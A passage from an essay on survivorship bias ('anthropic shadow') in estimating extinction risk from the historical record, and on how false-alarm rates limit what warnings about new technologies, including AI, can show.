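As q approaches zero, the gap grows without limit, which is why Ćirković distrusted the historical record for disasters that nobody could survive.

The same formula works for forecasts if p is the chance that a forecast of disaster comes true. Suppose a group of forecasters is right half the time. If humanity survives only one in a hundred of the disasters they predict, survivors will find that about 1 percent of the forecasts came true, and will probably dismiss the forecasters as frauds. If humanity survives 99 in a hundred, survivors will find that 49.7 percent came true. The formula therefore gives a reason to study *sub-extinction catastrophes*, disasters that kill many people but leave survivors able to record them. The surviving record of warnings about such disasters is almost the same as the one an observer who could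 not be killed would have kept.

A real disaster can be hard to place in the table. Ćirković had in mind an eruption like Toba's, in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, and mentioned a speculative theory that it left only about 1,000 humans alive. A q of 0.1 would suit an eruption that deadly. But Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, point out that most great ape species show no population collapse at the time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. People in South Africa also seem to have thrived before and after the eruption. The apes are especially good evidence because a disaster for gorillas would not have stopped humans from existing to study it. If Toba did little harm to most apes, human survival was probably not a fluke, and q for an eruption of that size is much closer to 1 than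 to 0.1.

Survivors can also overestimate how often disasters happen. The asteroid that struck at the end of the age of dinosaurs, about 65 million years ago, was between 10 and 20 kilometers across. Ćirković argues that a much larger asteroid would have prevented humans from evolving, and that a much smaller one would not have caused the mass extinction that led to us. Human geologists will therefore always find an impact of about this size in the Earth's past, even if such impacts are extremely rare on planets like ours.

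Statisticians face a similar problem when they study only the cases that lasted. *Likelihood-based inference for birth-death processes with composite birth mechanisms* (2026) simulated an infection that must eventually die out, kept only the runs in which it was still spreading when the simulation ended, and estimated its rates of spread with a formula that ignored this selection. The estimates were biased, even when the data included which mechanism had caused each new infection.

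Those researchers knew the true rates because they had chosen them. A survivor on a real planet has to estimate the rate from the evidence she finds, and she also knows that her planet survived.

### Why survivors need not raise their estimates

Suppose that eruptions kill everyone nine times out of ten, and that Jack, the lone Earthling in Thomas's thought experiment, finds traces of one eruption in the past eleven generations. Thomas argues that Jack should not correct this frequency for the missing eruptions. The correction would multiply it by 5.5, giving one eruption every two generations.

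To see why, suppose Jack considers only two rates, 1 in 11 and 1 in 2, and at first thinks them equally likely. Before he looks at any rocks, he knows that life has lasted eleven generations. At the lower rate, each generation has about an 8 percent chance of a fatal eruption, and life lasts that long about 39 percent of the time. At the higher rate, the chance is 45 percent per generation, and life lasts that long about 0.14 percent of the time. His survival favors the lower rate by about 281 to 1.

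Jack then finds one eruption in the rocks. Among survivors at the higher rate, 38.6 percent would find exactly one, compared with only 9.9 percent at the lower rate, where most would find none. By itself, this finding favors the higher rate by 3.9 to 1, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. But Jack must combine it with the evidence from his survival, and dividing 281 by 3.9 leaves odds of 72 to 1 in favor of the lower rate.

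A person who tossed a coin of unknown bias eleven times and got one head would also favor a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a 1 in 2 chance by 72 to 1, so the deadliness of the eruptions made no difference to Jack's answer. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel exactly at any rates, as long as Jack knows how deadly eruptions are. With a long enough history, Jack should become confident that the true rate is close to the one he found.

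The cancellation is easier to see if Jack learns the same facts in the opposite order. Suppose he counts the eruptions before he finds out whether any of them ended life. One eruption in eleven generations favors the lower rate by 72 to 1. He then learns that the eruption left survivors, which had a 10 percent chance whether eruptions are common or rare. The likelihood ratio for survival is therefore 1, and the evidence still favors the lower rate by 72 to 1. If there had been k eruptions, the chance that all of them left survivors would have been qᵏ, which does not depend on p. Thomas compares Jack to a man whose dog sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

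Survivors see too few eruptions, yet they should not raise their estimates to compensate. If there were a million worlds with each rate, about 391,000 of the low-rate worlds and about 1,400 of the high-rate worlds would last eleven generations. People in those 1,400 worlds would have seen an average of one eruption instead of the expected five or six. But a person who finds one eruption does not know which kind of world she lives in. About 38,600 of the surviving low-rate worlds would have exactly one eruption in their past, compared with about 540 of the high-rate ones. If everyone in these worlds multiplied their estimate by 5.5, they would be right in the 540 high-rate worlds but badly wrong in the 38,600 low-rate ones.

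Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how likely something was before the new evidence. In his example, a patient called Jones tests negative for a disease, on a test that misses only one case in a hundred and never gives a false alarm. The result is strong evidence that Jones is healthy. But if the odds that he was ill were 999 to 1 before the test, they are still about 10 to 1 afterwards. Similarly, one eruption in eleven generations may be strong evidence for a higher rate without making the higher rate likely.

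The figure of 5.5 would be correct if Jack already knew that eruptions happened in half of all generations and wanted to predict how many layers of ash he would find. He should then expect one layer for every eleven generations, which is 5.5 times lower than the true rate of eruptions. Thomas says he finds it hard to tell exactly what Ćirković and his colleagues were claiming. If they meant only this, they were right, but it would not support their conclusion that people underestimate the risk.

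### The green sky and the worms

Toby Crisford had already described the cancellation in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using an imaginary planet where catastrophes never kill anyone but each one might permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would imply. They have no reason to raise their estimate of the rate to correct for this, because the blue sky is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare, which cancels out the correction.

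Jonas Moss, a commenter, objected that these people could have seen a green sky, whereas nobody can see their own extinction. To make the cases alike, he replaced the people with worms that cannot live under a green sky. Moss thought a worm had to take the blue sky as given, so it could not use the sky as evidence, and nothing would cancel the bias. He later withdrew the objection.

Crisford answered with an example of two guns, one that fires 999 times out of 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at herself, pulls the trigger and survives. If she learns nothing from surviving, she has no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch guns survive both about one time in a thousand. A worm offered a second planet would face the same choice. If it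 ignored its own survival, it might leave a planet with a quiet past for one with a much higher rate of catastrophes.

The cancellation would fail if survivors compared themselves only with others who had survived the same dangers, but that would be a strange reason to doubt the geological record.

### A simulation of 100,000 worlds

Real disasters usually kill some people and spare others, whereas Ćirković considers only survival or extinction. A blogger studied partial losses by simulating 100,000 worlds. Each world started with ten people and grew toward a randomly chosen ceiling of up to ten million. Disasters came in fifty sizes, killing 2 percent of the population, 4 percent, and so on up to 100 percent, and each size had a 1 percent chance of striking in any year. A world died out if its population fell below one. The blogger then calculated how often an average observer, with perfect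 knowledge of her own world's past, would think each size of disaster happened.

As expected, observers greatly underestimated how often disasters killed everyone. They underestimated the frequency of less deadly disasters by surprisingly little, because most worlds that survived a disaster eventually had about as many observers as they would have had without it, and those observers had records of it.

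The shortfall grew when disasters did permanent damage. In a second version, any disaster that killed at least 82 percent of the population also slowed the world's later growth and lowered its ceiling, though lucky events could do the reverse. Average observers then underestimated the chance of the worst survivable disasters by about half. The table shows the same twofold gap for a very rare disaster when q is 0.5.

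The simulation suggests that, for disasters that leave survivors, q depends less on the number of deaths than on how many people are around later to look back. A plague that killed half of humanity would leave almost no gap in the record if the population recovered within a few generations, but a disaster that killed fewer people and permanently halved the population would leave a bigger one.

The blogger warned that these figures depended on the settings and did not treat them as measurements. When populations could grow without limit, for example, a single lucky world tended to end up with nearly all the observers. The blogger suspected that the real effect was much stronger, partly because humanity has had so many close calls and partly because of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in such a large universe.

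But the blogger also concluded that humanity's luck was unlikely to last, which the simulation does not support. Every simulated world had the same chance of each disaster, so survival could not be evidence of living in a safer world. Like the study of infections, the program measured how far survivors' histories differ from the average when the danger is fixed. Real people don't know how dangerous their world is, so their survival is evidence that the danger is lower.

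### Near misses

Another blogger argued that lists of near misses do not escape the filter, even though near misses leave witnesses. The blogger reproduced long lists of accidents, including 42 nuclear close calls and 57 laboratory leaks, and argued that people can learn basically nothing about the risk of extinction from having survived them. The blogger wrote that the world would look the same to us whether humanity's luck had been one in a hundred or one in a trillion.

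A critic replied that none of these incidents would have ended humanity, so the filter could not have hidden any extinctions. A single nuclear bomb could kill a few hundred thousand people at most, and he estimated that even a war set off by one of the nuclear incidents would have killed no more than a quarter of the world's population. He also thought it would have been very hard to make a germ that could kill everyone, because there are too many isolated groups of people and the human immune system is too good. The blogger answered that the filter would still operate if a disaster killed 90, 50 or 10 percent of people, because a world that loses a tenth of its people has a tenth fewer observers.

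They were both partly right, and the formula shows how much the disagreement matters. If a war permanently removes a quarter of all observers, q is effectively 0.75, and even for a very rare war the gap is only a factor of about 1.33. The factor is about 1.11 for a loss of 10 percent and 10 for a loss of 90 percent. The critic's estimate may be too low, since he assumed each side had only a few thousand bombs, far fewer than the real arsenals at their peak. The blogger who ran the simulation cited estimates that an all-out war today would kill around 70 percent of humanity, which would make the factor about 3.3. These figures all assume that the population never recovers, and by Thomas's argument none of them justifies raising an estimate taken from history.

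According to the review article *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the many environments where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, to cause extinction. Most laboratory accidents fall far short of this. A nuclear war might meet these conditions if its smoke blocked enough sunlight, but the two sides in the quarrel disagreed about how likely that was.

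A commenter on the LessWrong post *The anthropic principle* thought that the lesson of the Cold War depended on how many people would have survived a nuclear launch. If a single launch would quickly have led to extinction, the close calls might have involved improbable luck. If a launch would usually have left many survivors, most survivors of a cold war as dangerous as the stories suggest would remember a nuclear exchange. We don't remember one, which would then be ordinary evidence that the close calls were less close than they sound.

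Reed's *Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology* defends the more worrying reading by analogy with the fine-tuning of physics. Some philosophers deny that physical constants that permit life are evidence for God, because if there are many universes, some will have such constants by chance. Reed argues that if this objection works, a similar one works for nuclear risk. Some worlds among many would avoid nuclear catastrophe even if the danger were very high, so people could not infer from their escape that the danger had been low.

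A commenter on Reed's argument asked about a bomber crash in North Carolina, in which a nuclear weapon might have detonated but did not. An explosion would have been terrible for the region, but nearly everyone else on Earth would have survived. If such accidents usually led to detonations, most observers should have some detonations in their history. The absence of detonations is therefore evidence about how safe the weapons are, and the anthropic shadow has almost no effect on that evidence.

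The list of 42 close calls is likewise evidence both that dangerous situations were common and that they seldom led to war. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been about 1.2 percent, compared with about 66 percent if each had a 1 percent chance. The absence of war therefore favors the lower figure by 55 to 1. These numbers are only an illustration, because the real incidents varied a great deal and some probably had almost no chance of starting a war. But anyone who cites the length of the list as proof of extraordinary luck has to explain why the simpler conclusion, that most close calls were not very close, is wrong.

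### Natural risk from the age of the Earth

Some researchers have tried to estimate natural dangers without assuming that our survival is evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom did this for disasters such as vacuum decay by asking why the Earth formed so late. If such disasters are τ billion years apart on average, a region of space escapes them for t billion years with probability e^(−t/τ). To find when a typical observer's planet should have formed, they multiplied this probability by an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time since the Big Bang.

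For example, if disasters are one billion years apart, a planet that formed two billion years before the Earth is about 7.4 times as likely as the Earth to survive long enough to produce observers. If they are ten billion years apart, it is only about 1.2 times as likely. Frequent disasters would therefore make a late planet like ours an unusual place for observers. Nobody knows how long life usually takes to produce observers, but these ratios don't depend on it, because the delay reduces the chances of early and late planets by the same proportion.

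This calculation gives the lower limits mentioned earlier, of 2.5 billion years between disasters at 95 percent confidence and 1.1 billion at 99.9 percent. Tegmark and Bostrom thought errors in the planet formation estimate could change these limits by about 20 percent, which would not affect their conclusion that the risk is tiny on a human timescale.

Thomas prefers a limit of 4.5 billion years, which he gets by counting our survival as evidence too. At that value of τ, the chance of escaping such a disaster since the Big Bang, e^(−13.7/τ), is about 5 percent. The same calculation at 99.9 percent confidence gives about 2 billion years. His bounds are less than twice as long as Tegmark and Bostrom's, so the philosophical dispute makes little practical difference here.

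### Natural risk from the age of our species

Tegmark and Bostrom's limit covers only disasters that would permanently sterilize a planet, so it excludes an eruption that killed all humans but not all other life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the age of our species to cover all natural causes of human extinction, including unknown ones. If the annual risk is μ, humans last at least t years with probability e^(−μt). The researchers set t to 200,000 and compared each possible value of μ with a very low one, one in 100 million a year.

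"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" concludes that the yearly risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below about one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. Humanity would be about a million times less likely to survive 200,000 years at the first limit than at a very low risk, and about ten times less likely at the second. Counting from two million years ago, when the first members of the genus *Homo* lived, lowers the second limit to one in 870,000. These limits are based on likelihood ratios, so a person with strong independent evidence of a high risk should weigh that as well.

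The researchers then tested how much their estimates could be off because a species may need a long time to produce observers. In one model, a species has a constant chance of becoming an observer each year. Even when they made this chance so small that observers would normally take billions of years to appear, the limit of one in 14,000 a year rose by only about a fifth, and the less strict limits stayed within a factor of two of their original values.

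The effect is small because species that face a high risk of extinction must become observers quickly if they are to do so at all. If species normally die out after about 1,000 years and normally need a million years to become observers, the few that succeed will typically do so after about 1,000 years. Our species has a much longer past than that, so a high risk remains unlikely even if observers are rare.

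This reasoning fails if early observers are practically impossible, as in the extreme case where every species needs exactly 200,000 years to develop science. Models with many necessary steps can come close to this, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought them implausible. At an average of one extinction every 10,000 years, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in 500 million by their formula, though they give it as one in 200 million. They asked why anyone should allow for that much luck but rule out a species developing science unusually fast. They also pointed to artwork and advanced tools in Africa dating back as far as 164,000 years, more than 100,000 years before similar behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so development evidently did not follow a fixed schedule.

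Thomas thinks this defense is unnecessary. The evidence is that humans have survived for 200,000 years and have become observers by now. He splits the probability of this evidence into two factors. The first is the chance of surviving that long, which depends on the risk of extinction. The second is the chance that humans would have become observers by now, given that they survived. Because the second factor is the same for every level of risk, it multiplies all their likelihoods by the same number and does not affect how they compare.

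Readers who reject this argument can still check the limits against evidence that the filter barely affects. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues looked at other species, whose extinction would not have prevented anyone from studying fossils. The highest estimate they found for mammals was 1.8 extinctions per million years for each species, or a chance of about 1 in 560,000 each year. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and a typical human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Asteroids at least five kilometers across hit Earth about once every six million years, and even a generous count of mass extinctions gives 18 in the past 541 million years. By one estimate, volcanic eruptions of over 1,000 cubic kilometers happen every 17,000 years, far more often than once in 87,000 years. However, Toba was among the largest of these eruptions, and humans survived it.

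### The limits for new technology

These estimates apply to dangers that have stayed the same or become less serious over time. The threat from asteroids is much the same today as it was 100,000 years ago. But nuclear weapons threatened no one before 1945, so 200,000 years of survival cannot rule out a high risk from them. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude such dangers from their bound for a similar reason. Human technology might sterilize planets only after observers had appeared on them, and would then have no effect on how early those observers' planets formed.

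Particle accelerators are a partial exception. Physicists had worried that collisions in the accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York, might destroy the Earth. But cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, and a report for the laboratory estimated that any such disaster would happen naturally at least 1,000 times as often as the machine would cause it. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with their limit of roughly one natural disaster in a billion years and concluded that the annual risk from accelerators was at most one in a trillion. This method worked because the dangerous event, if it was possible, had been happening in space for billions of years. It can't be used for nuclear arsenals or artificial intelligence, which have no similar counterpart in nature.

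The limit on natural risks can still show how much a modern danger would have to differ from an ancient one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for a natural disease to have more than a one in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, air travel and other modern conditions must have made disease at least 14 times more dangerous, and perhaps more than 870 times. That may be true, but anyone who claims the risk is that high should be able to explain how modern conditions increased it so much.

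They offer a rough comparison for nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If he was right, and if only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000. This is more than four times their highest limit for all natural causes combined. Both numbers in the calculation are guesses, and the many close calls that did not lead to nuclear war are some reason to think Kennedy's was too high.

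The nuclear age is too short to improve much on such guesses. If we apply the formula used for the age of the species to the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, with the milder, tenfold standard, we can rule out only an annual extinction risk above about 2.8 percent. For a machine that nobody has built yet, t is zero, so e^(−μt) is 1 for every value of μ, and our survival so far can't rule out any of them.

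## What the record can still measure: false alarms

We learn almost nothing about a dangerous machine from the years before anyone builds it, but we can use those years to measure how often people predict extinction when none is coming. To see why this is useful, suppose the village weather forecaster, whose notebook loses a page whenever it rains, now writes a forecast in it every day, whether or not she expects rain. The villagers still can't find out how often she foresaw rain, because the pages for rainy days are gone. But they can count how many pages from a hundred dry days contain a forecast of rain. If only five do, her next forecast of rain may deserve attention, but if all hundred do, the villagers can ignore her forecasts because she predicts rain every day.

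### The most that a warning can be worth

The *hit rate* is the share of catastrophes that somebody forecast beforehand. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of periods without a catastrophe in which somebody forecast one anyway. To find the likelihood ratio of a warning, divide the first by the second:

likelihood ratio = hit rate / false-alarm rate

Nobody can observe the hit rate for extinction, since every hit would have killed the people keeping score. But no hit rate can be higher than 1, so there is a limit:

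likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / false-alarm rate

Survivors can estimate the false-alarm rate from their own past. Survivorship does not bias this estimate, because the rate concerns only periods without an extinction, and those are the only periods survivors have lived through.

The limit can be illustrated with made-up numbers. If somebody predicts the end of the world in every decade, the false-alarm rate is 100 percent and the likelihood ratio can't be more than 1, so the mere existence of a prediction is no reason to raise one's estimate of the risk. Now suppose that one kind of warning appeared in 5 of 100 quiet decades (those that ended without an extinction). Such a warning could raise the estimated odds of extinction at most 20-fold. The table shows the largest effect a warning could have on someone who had put the chance of extinction in the coming decade at 0.1 percent, and on someone who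 had put it at 1 percent.

| False-alarm rate | Largest possible likelihood ratio | New chance, starting from 0.1% | New chance, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 5 | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 20 | 2.0% | 16.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 9.1% | 50.3% |

These are upper limits, and the true effect could be much smaller. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 20 only if a warning of that kind would come before every extinction. If it would come before half of them, the ratio is 10. If it would come before one in twenty, the ratio is 1 and the warning is no evidence either way. If it would come before fewer than that, the ratio is below 1 and a warning would slightly lower the probability of extinction.

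People who cite the failure record usually have a different figure in mind, the *precision* of extinction forecasts, which is the share that came true. That share is zero, and the filter guarantees it. Two prophets who lived through the same hundred quiet decades would both have a precision of zero, even if one predicted the end in every decade and the other only once. But the first prophet's next warning would leave the odds of extinction unchanged, while the second's could multiply them by as much as 100.

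### Lists of fears that came to nothing

To estimate a false-alarm rate, a researcher needs to know about the periods when nobody raised an alarm as well as those when somebody did. But most of the evidence people cite comes from lists of alarms. The best known is Pessimists Archive, a website and newsletter that collects old newspaper warnings about new technology and is supported by organizations that want to defend technological progress. It has covered the campaigns against beepers and the Walkman, and a century of predictions that robots were about to take all the jobs. An essay in the Daily Maverick calls all the clippings "amusing in hindsight".

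Feifer (2018), who worked with one of the archive's writers on a podcast of the same name, read old warnings about dozens of innovations "now taken for granted" and concluded that technological fear-mongering had a poor track record. But people take an innovation for granted only if it didn't end in disaster, so his sample contained only warnings that had already proved wrong.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, cited past fears about new technology in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. He and Melanie Mitchell argued against Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, opposing the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). LeCun said that Socrates had opposed writing because people would lose their memories, and that the Catholic Church had feared that printing would cost it control of its dogma. Bengio argued that AI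 was unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier, and that they had once thought passengers on a train going 50 kilometers an hour would not be able to breathe.

The Church's fear of printing is a strange example of a groundless fear, because printing did contribute a good deal to the Church's loss of control over doctrine in much of Europe.

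In the same month, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, a16z. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, had set off a moral panic, and he cited the archive for this. He also accepted that many new technologies have had bad results, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. If he is right that every important technology causes a panic, then harmful and harmless ones do so equally often, and a panic has a likelihood ratio of 1. In that case, the panic over AI is evidence of neither danger nor safety. Andreessen bases his case for safety on a separate argument, that AI is code with no goals of its own and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

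A reader can't work out a false-alarm rate from such an archive, even if every entry is accurate. In each of the two invented histories of technology below, counted by technology instead of by decade, an archivist has found 60 fears that came to nothing.

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Feared, turned out harmless (the archive) | 60 | 60 |
| Not feared, turned out harmless | 900 | 40 |
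| Feared, turned out harmful | 30 | 3 |
| Not feared, turned out harmful | 10 | 37 |
| False-alarm rate | 6.25% | 60% |
| Hit rate | 75% | 7.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a warning | 12 | 0.125 |

In the first history, people should take warnings seriously, because a warning multiplies the odds of harm by 12. In the second, a warning divides those odds by 8. Someone who reads only the archive would see the same 60 clippings in both histories.

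Lists of foolish fears leave out airships because the people who said airships were too dangerous for mass transport were right. One critic of LeCun and Andreessen therefore called their argument circular, since it puts AI among the safe technologies before anyone knows whether it is safe.

LeCun could answer that most new technologies are safe, so leaving out a few bad ones makes little difference. The critic thought this improbable, because it would be hard to explain why governments set up safety regulators. That is a weak reply, since a country might well want regulators even if only one technology in fifty did serious harm. Settling the question would require counting how many technologies had proved harmful, which neither side had done.

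A commenter made a better case for LeCun's side. Fire and engines were not safe at first, and there are far more wrong ways to build an engine than right ones. Engineers found the right ones by trial and error, after many vehicles had burned, and even fighter jets now carry firefighting equipment despite the extra weight. The commenter thought people could make AI safe in the same way, as long as they could clean up after their early mistakes. The worst a fire could do was burn down a city, as happened in Chicago. People who predict extinction doubt that we would get a second try with AI, because a powerful enough machine might kill or overpower everyone before they could react.

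If the commenter is right about engines, some of the old warnings were correct when people made them. A warning in the early days that engines would set vehicles on fire was not a false alarm, although it might look silly to someone who has only driven a modern car.

### The trouble with coffee

*The doomers were right*, by algon33, mentions that LeCun has also compared fears about AI to fears about coffee. The argument is that people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine too. A blogger who had heard many arguments like this tried to find a version that made sense. Perhaps the example was meant to remind people of other needless panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But people can also remember dangers that almost everyone underestimated, such as tobacco, leaded gasoline and the painkiller OxyContin. The argument would therefore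 have to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers. The blogger thought that nobody had shown this, and that perhaps nobody could.

The blogger also considered whether coffee might be weak evidence that could add up with other examples. That depends on how people find their examples. Suppose a hundred factors affect who wins a war, and someone tells us that Russia has better tanks than Ukraine. If she was looking for Russian advantages, we learn only that Russia is ahead in at least one of the hundred, which we could have guessed. If she picked one of the hundred at random, her report is slight evidence that Russia will win.

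Suppose that either 90 percent or 10 percent of past warnings about technology were false. Someone who goes looking for a false warning will find one in either case, so her example has a likelihood ratio of 1. If she drew one warning at random and it was false, the ratio would be 9 to 1 in favor of the higher figure. One random warning would therefore be better evidence of how often warnings are false than a website of chosen ones.

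People who worry about AI choose their examples too, and the blogger admitted enjoying one of them. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of a way to produce one. This one case shows that an expert can wrongly call something impossible, but not how often that happens.

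The warning about coffee may not have been a false alarm. Monarchs feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and people who met in them helped organize the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. In October 2025, algon33 argued that many famous warnings regarded as mistaken had similarly come true. Television and the Internet damaged people's ability to read difficult books, machines put textile workers out of work, and books made people worse at memorizing long poems. But algon33 conceded that the prophets got many details wrong and expected much more damage than there was, and thought the innovations were worth it.

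A warning can be true or false depending on how it is worded. "Coffee houses will breed rebels" was true, and "coffee houses will destroy society" was false. If people choose the wording after they know what happened, they can turn almost any false alarm into a hit by picking a mild version, or almost any hit into a false alarm by quoting the most extreme version.

A commenter answered algon33 with a list of misses, including a prediction that the Rapture would happen the previous month. But the commenter also thought that picking examples was a very poor way to settle the matter in either direction. Skeptics claim that people are biased toward apocalyptic thinking, not that new technology never does harm, and refuting them would require unbiased data. Another commenter pointed out that algon33's prophets had predicted moral decline, not an apocalypse. That objection is more damaging if the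 question is extinction, because none of the prophets had expected television or coffee to kill everyone.

### Whether the old fears were about extinction

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum checked several of the standard examples after the investor Sarah Guo claimed that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. The writer found that Victorian doctors had worried that the shaking and speed of trains might bring on "railway madness" in passengers, but found no sign that anyone had expected trains to end the world. A long search turned up no such prediction about electricity either. People were afraid of being electrocuted, which was reasonable in New York, where a lineman had died among the overhead wires in full view of the public. The writer also found no credible claim that nuclear power stations would end the world.

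The Large Hadron Collider attracted a real extinction forecast. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he believed it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But he was not a physicist, and the physicists who had studied the question agreed there was no danger.

The fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 is harder to classify. Some people expected planes to crash and nuclear missiles to launch themselves, and almost nothing happened. But programmers had been repairing the fault for over a decade, and governments had spent billions of dollars on it. The prediction may therefore have been a *self-defeating warning*, which looks false afterwards because it prompted people to prevent the harm. In the discussion of algon33's essay, a commenter had heard that countries which did little about the fault had no serious trouble either, which would suggest the danger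 was exaggerated. Others replied that these countries had used software that Western companies had already repaired, or had few old computers to worry about. Both explanations are plausible, so such cases should be counted separately from ordinary false alarms.

The forum writer concluded that in every case, either some of the public feared the end of the world but the experts did not, or hardly anyone feared it. If so, most entries in the usual lists don't belong in a count of false alarms about extinction. But the writer, who was openly worried about AI, had chosen only a handful of cases and had left out nuclear weapons as a separate case. According to Palladium, Szilard popularized the idea of a "cobalt bomb" in 1950, which would spread fallout that stayed deadly for years, and many people came to fear that a nuclear war would destroy all life. Szilard was a leading nuclear physicist,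 so AI researchers are not the first experts to warn of extinction from a technology in their own field.

Another candidate came up in the comments on *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, a post on the same forum. In about 2005, an organization called the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology warned of arms races in molecular machinery and of "grey goo", tiny machines that might copy themselves out of control. It expected the technology within about ten years and proposed that a single international body control all development of it. The engineering turned out to be far too difficult, so the forecast was wrong about when the machines would arrive. But unlike the collider, which has run for years without the feared disaster, the machines have never been built, so nobody has tested whether they would be dangerous.

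The forum writer also looked for failed forecasts about AI itself, since critics often accuse AI safety researchers of raising false alarms. None of the accusations the writer examined cited a specific prediction that had proved false. Some critics had treated calls for regulation as forecasts of disaster. Others blamed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, but nobody can refute his 2023 forecast before 2043, because it said that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years. The writer then asked for examples on Twitter, and no reply contained a clear failure. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, however, and many of them were sympathetic to the writer's views.

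The closest thing to a failed forecast that the search found was a report that the protest group StopAI had once said every AI model above a certain size risked causing extinction. Companies had already exceeded that size. The writer couldn't confirm the report but did not find it surprising. The search is some evidence that dated forecasts of AI catastrophe had rarely failed by then. It is weaker evidence that the forecasters are careful, because many of them, including Yudkowsky, refuse to give dates. The writer agreed that it would be fair to accuse AI safety researchers of crying wolf if no AI able to overpower humanity appeared within ten years.

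### A century of popular apocalypses

Ben Landau-Taylor's survey in Palladium picks its cases by how popular they were, which is a better rule than picking them because they failed. He finds no widespread fear of a technological apocalypse from the start of the Industrial Revolution, in about the 1770s, until the First World War. Some nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. Since 1918 there has nearly always been at least one such fear. The feared causes have been ever more powerful weapons, radioactive fallout, overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI. The public loses interest in each one after about twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted it.

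We can use his dates to roughly estimate a false-alarm rate. None of the fifteen decades from 1770 to 1919 had a popular fear of technological apocalypse for most of its length, and all ten decades from 1920 to 2019 did. Ten out of 25 is 40 percent, so the arrival of such a fear could multiply the odds of disaster by at most 2.5. If we use only the last ten decades, the rate is 100 percent and the limit is 1.

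The second figure is probably the better guide to a warning made today. Landau-Taylor thinks that the two world wars convinced people that humanity is bound to destroy itself with technology, and that stories about this have had a large audience ever since. With an audience like that, people would keep predicting an apocalypse whether or not a disaster was near.

The estimate is crude because Landau-Taylor has no fixed test of popularity, and because many of the fears on his list were about the end of civilization, which many people would survive. But a count by decades can include even the most careful authors, who he says describe possible scenarios without predicting them.

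The popularity of fears about AI in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence that AI is dangerous. Landau-Taylor doesn't conclude that the fears are false. He thinks technology's destructive power does grow over time, and that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

### Narrower kinds of warning

People who take the AI warnings seriously will say that they are impressed by who is giving the warnings, not by how popular the fear is. Many of the people who build AI say that it could kill everyone, and warnings like that have been much rarer than popular fears in general. A rarer kind of warning has a lower false-alarm rate, so its likelihood ratio can be higher.

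Describing a warning in enough detail can make it look rare. Suppose that extinction forecasts of some kind have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and that one in a thousand of them comes from a left-handed chemist. The false-alarm rate for left-handed chemists is then 0.005 percent, and the largest possible likelihood ratio rises from 20 to 20,000. But these chemists know no more than anyone else, so they would also foresee only a thousandth as many real extinctions, and the true likelihood ratio stays the same.

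A narrower description helps only if its details are more common in warnings that come before real disasters than in false ones. No one can check this in the record for extinction, so people have to argue about it in other ways. Engineers presumably know more than preachers about what their own machines might do. But Andreessen suspects that some people who build AI exaggerate its dangers to make their work seem more important, and that professional safety researchers are paid to be alarmed. To the extent that he is right, these people would issue warnings in quiet decades too. His suspicion is hard to test with AI alone, but a researcher could find out how often the builders of earlier technologies raised false alarms.

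### What a fair sample would look like

The forum post asking for a dataset proposed something close to this. Its author wanted a list of past claims that a new technology would cause a catastrophe. The list would record whether several people working on the technology had believed it was dangerous, and whether the argument could have withstood criticism at the time. The author thought it would be worth paying researchers up to $20,000 to make one. Such a list would be much better than a collection of amusing press clippings, but it would leave out the harmless technologies that nobody feared, so it would not be enough to calculate a false-alarm rate.

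In a fair sample, researchers would choose their cases by a rule fixed before they looked at any outcomes. They could, for example, take every tenth invention in the technical encyclopedias of 1900, 1925 and 1950. The encyclopedias would have to be old, because a modern one might leave out inventions that people had abandoned as too dangerous. The researchers would search the same newspapers and scientific journals for warnings about each invention during its first twenty years, and would keep an invention in the sample even if they found none.

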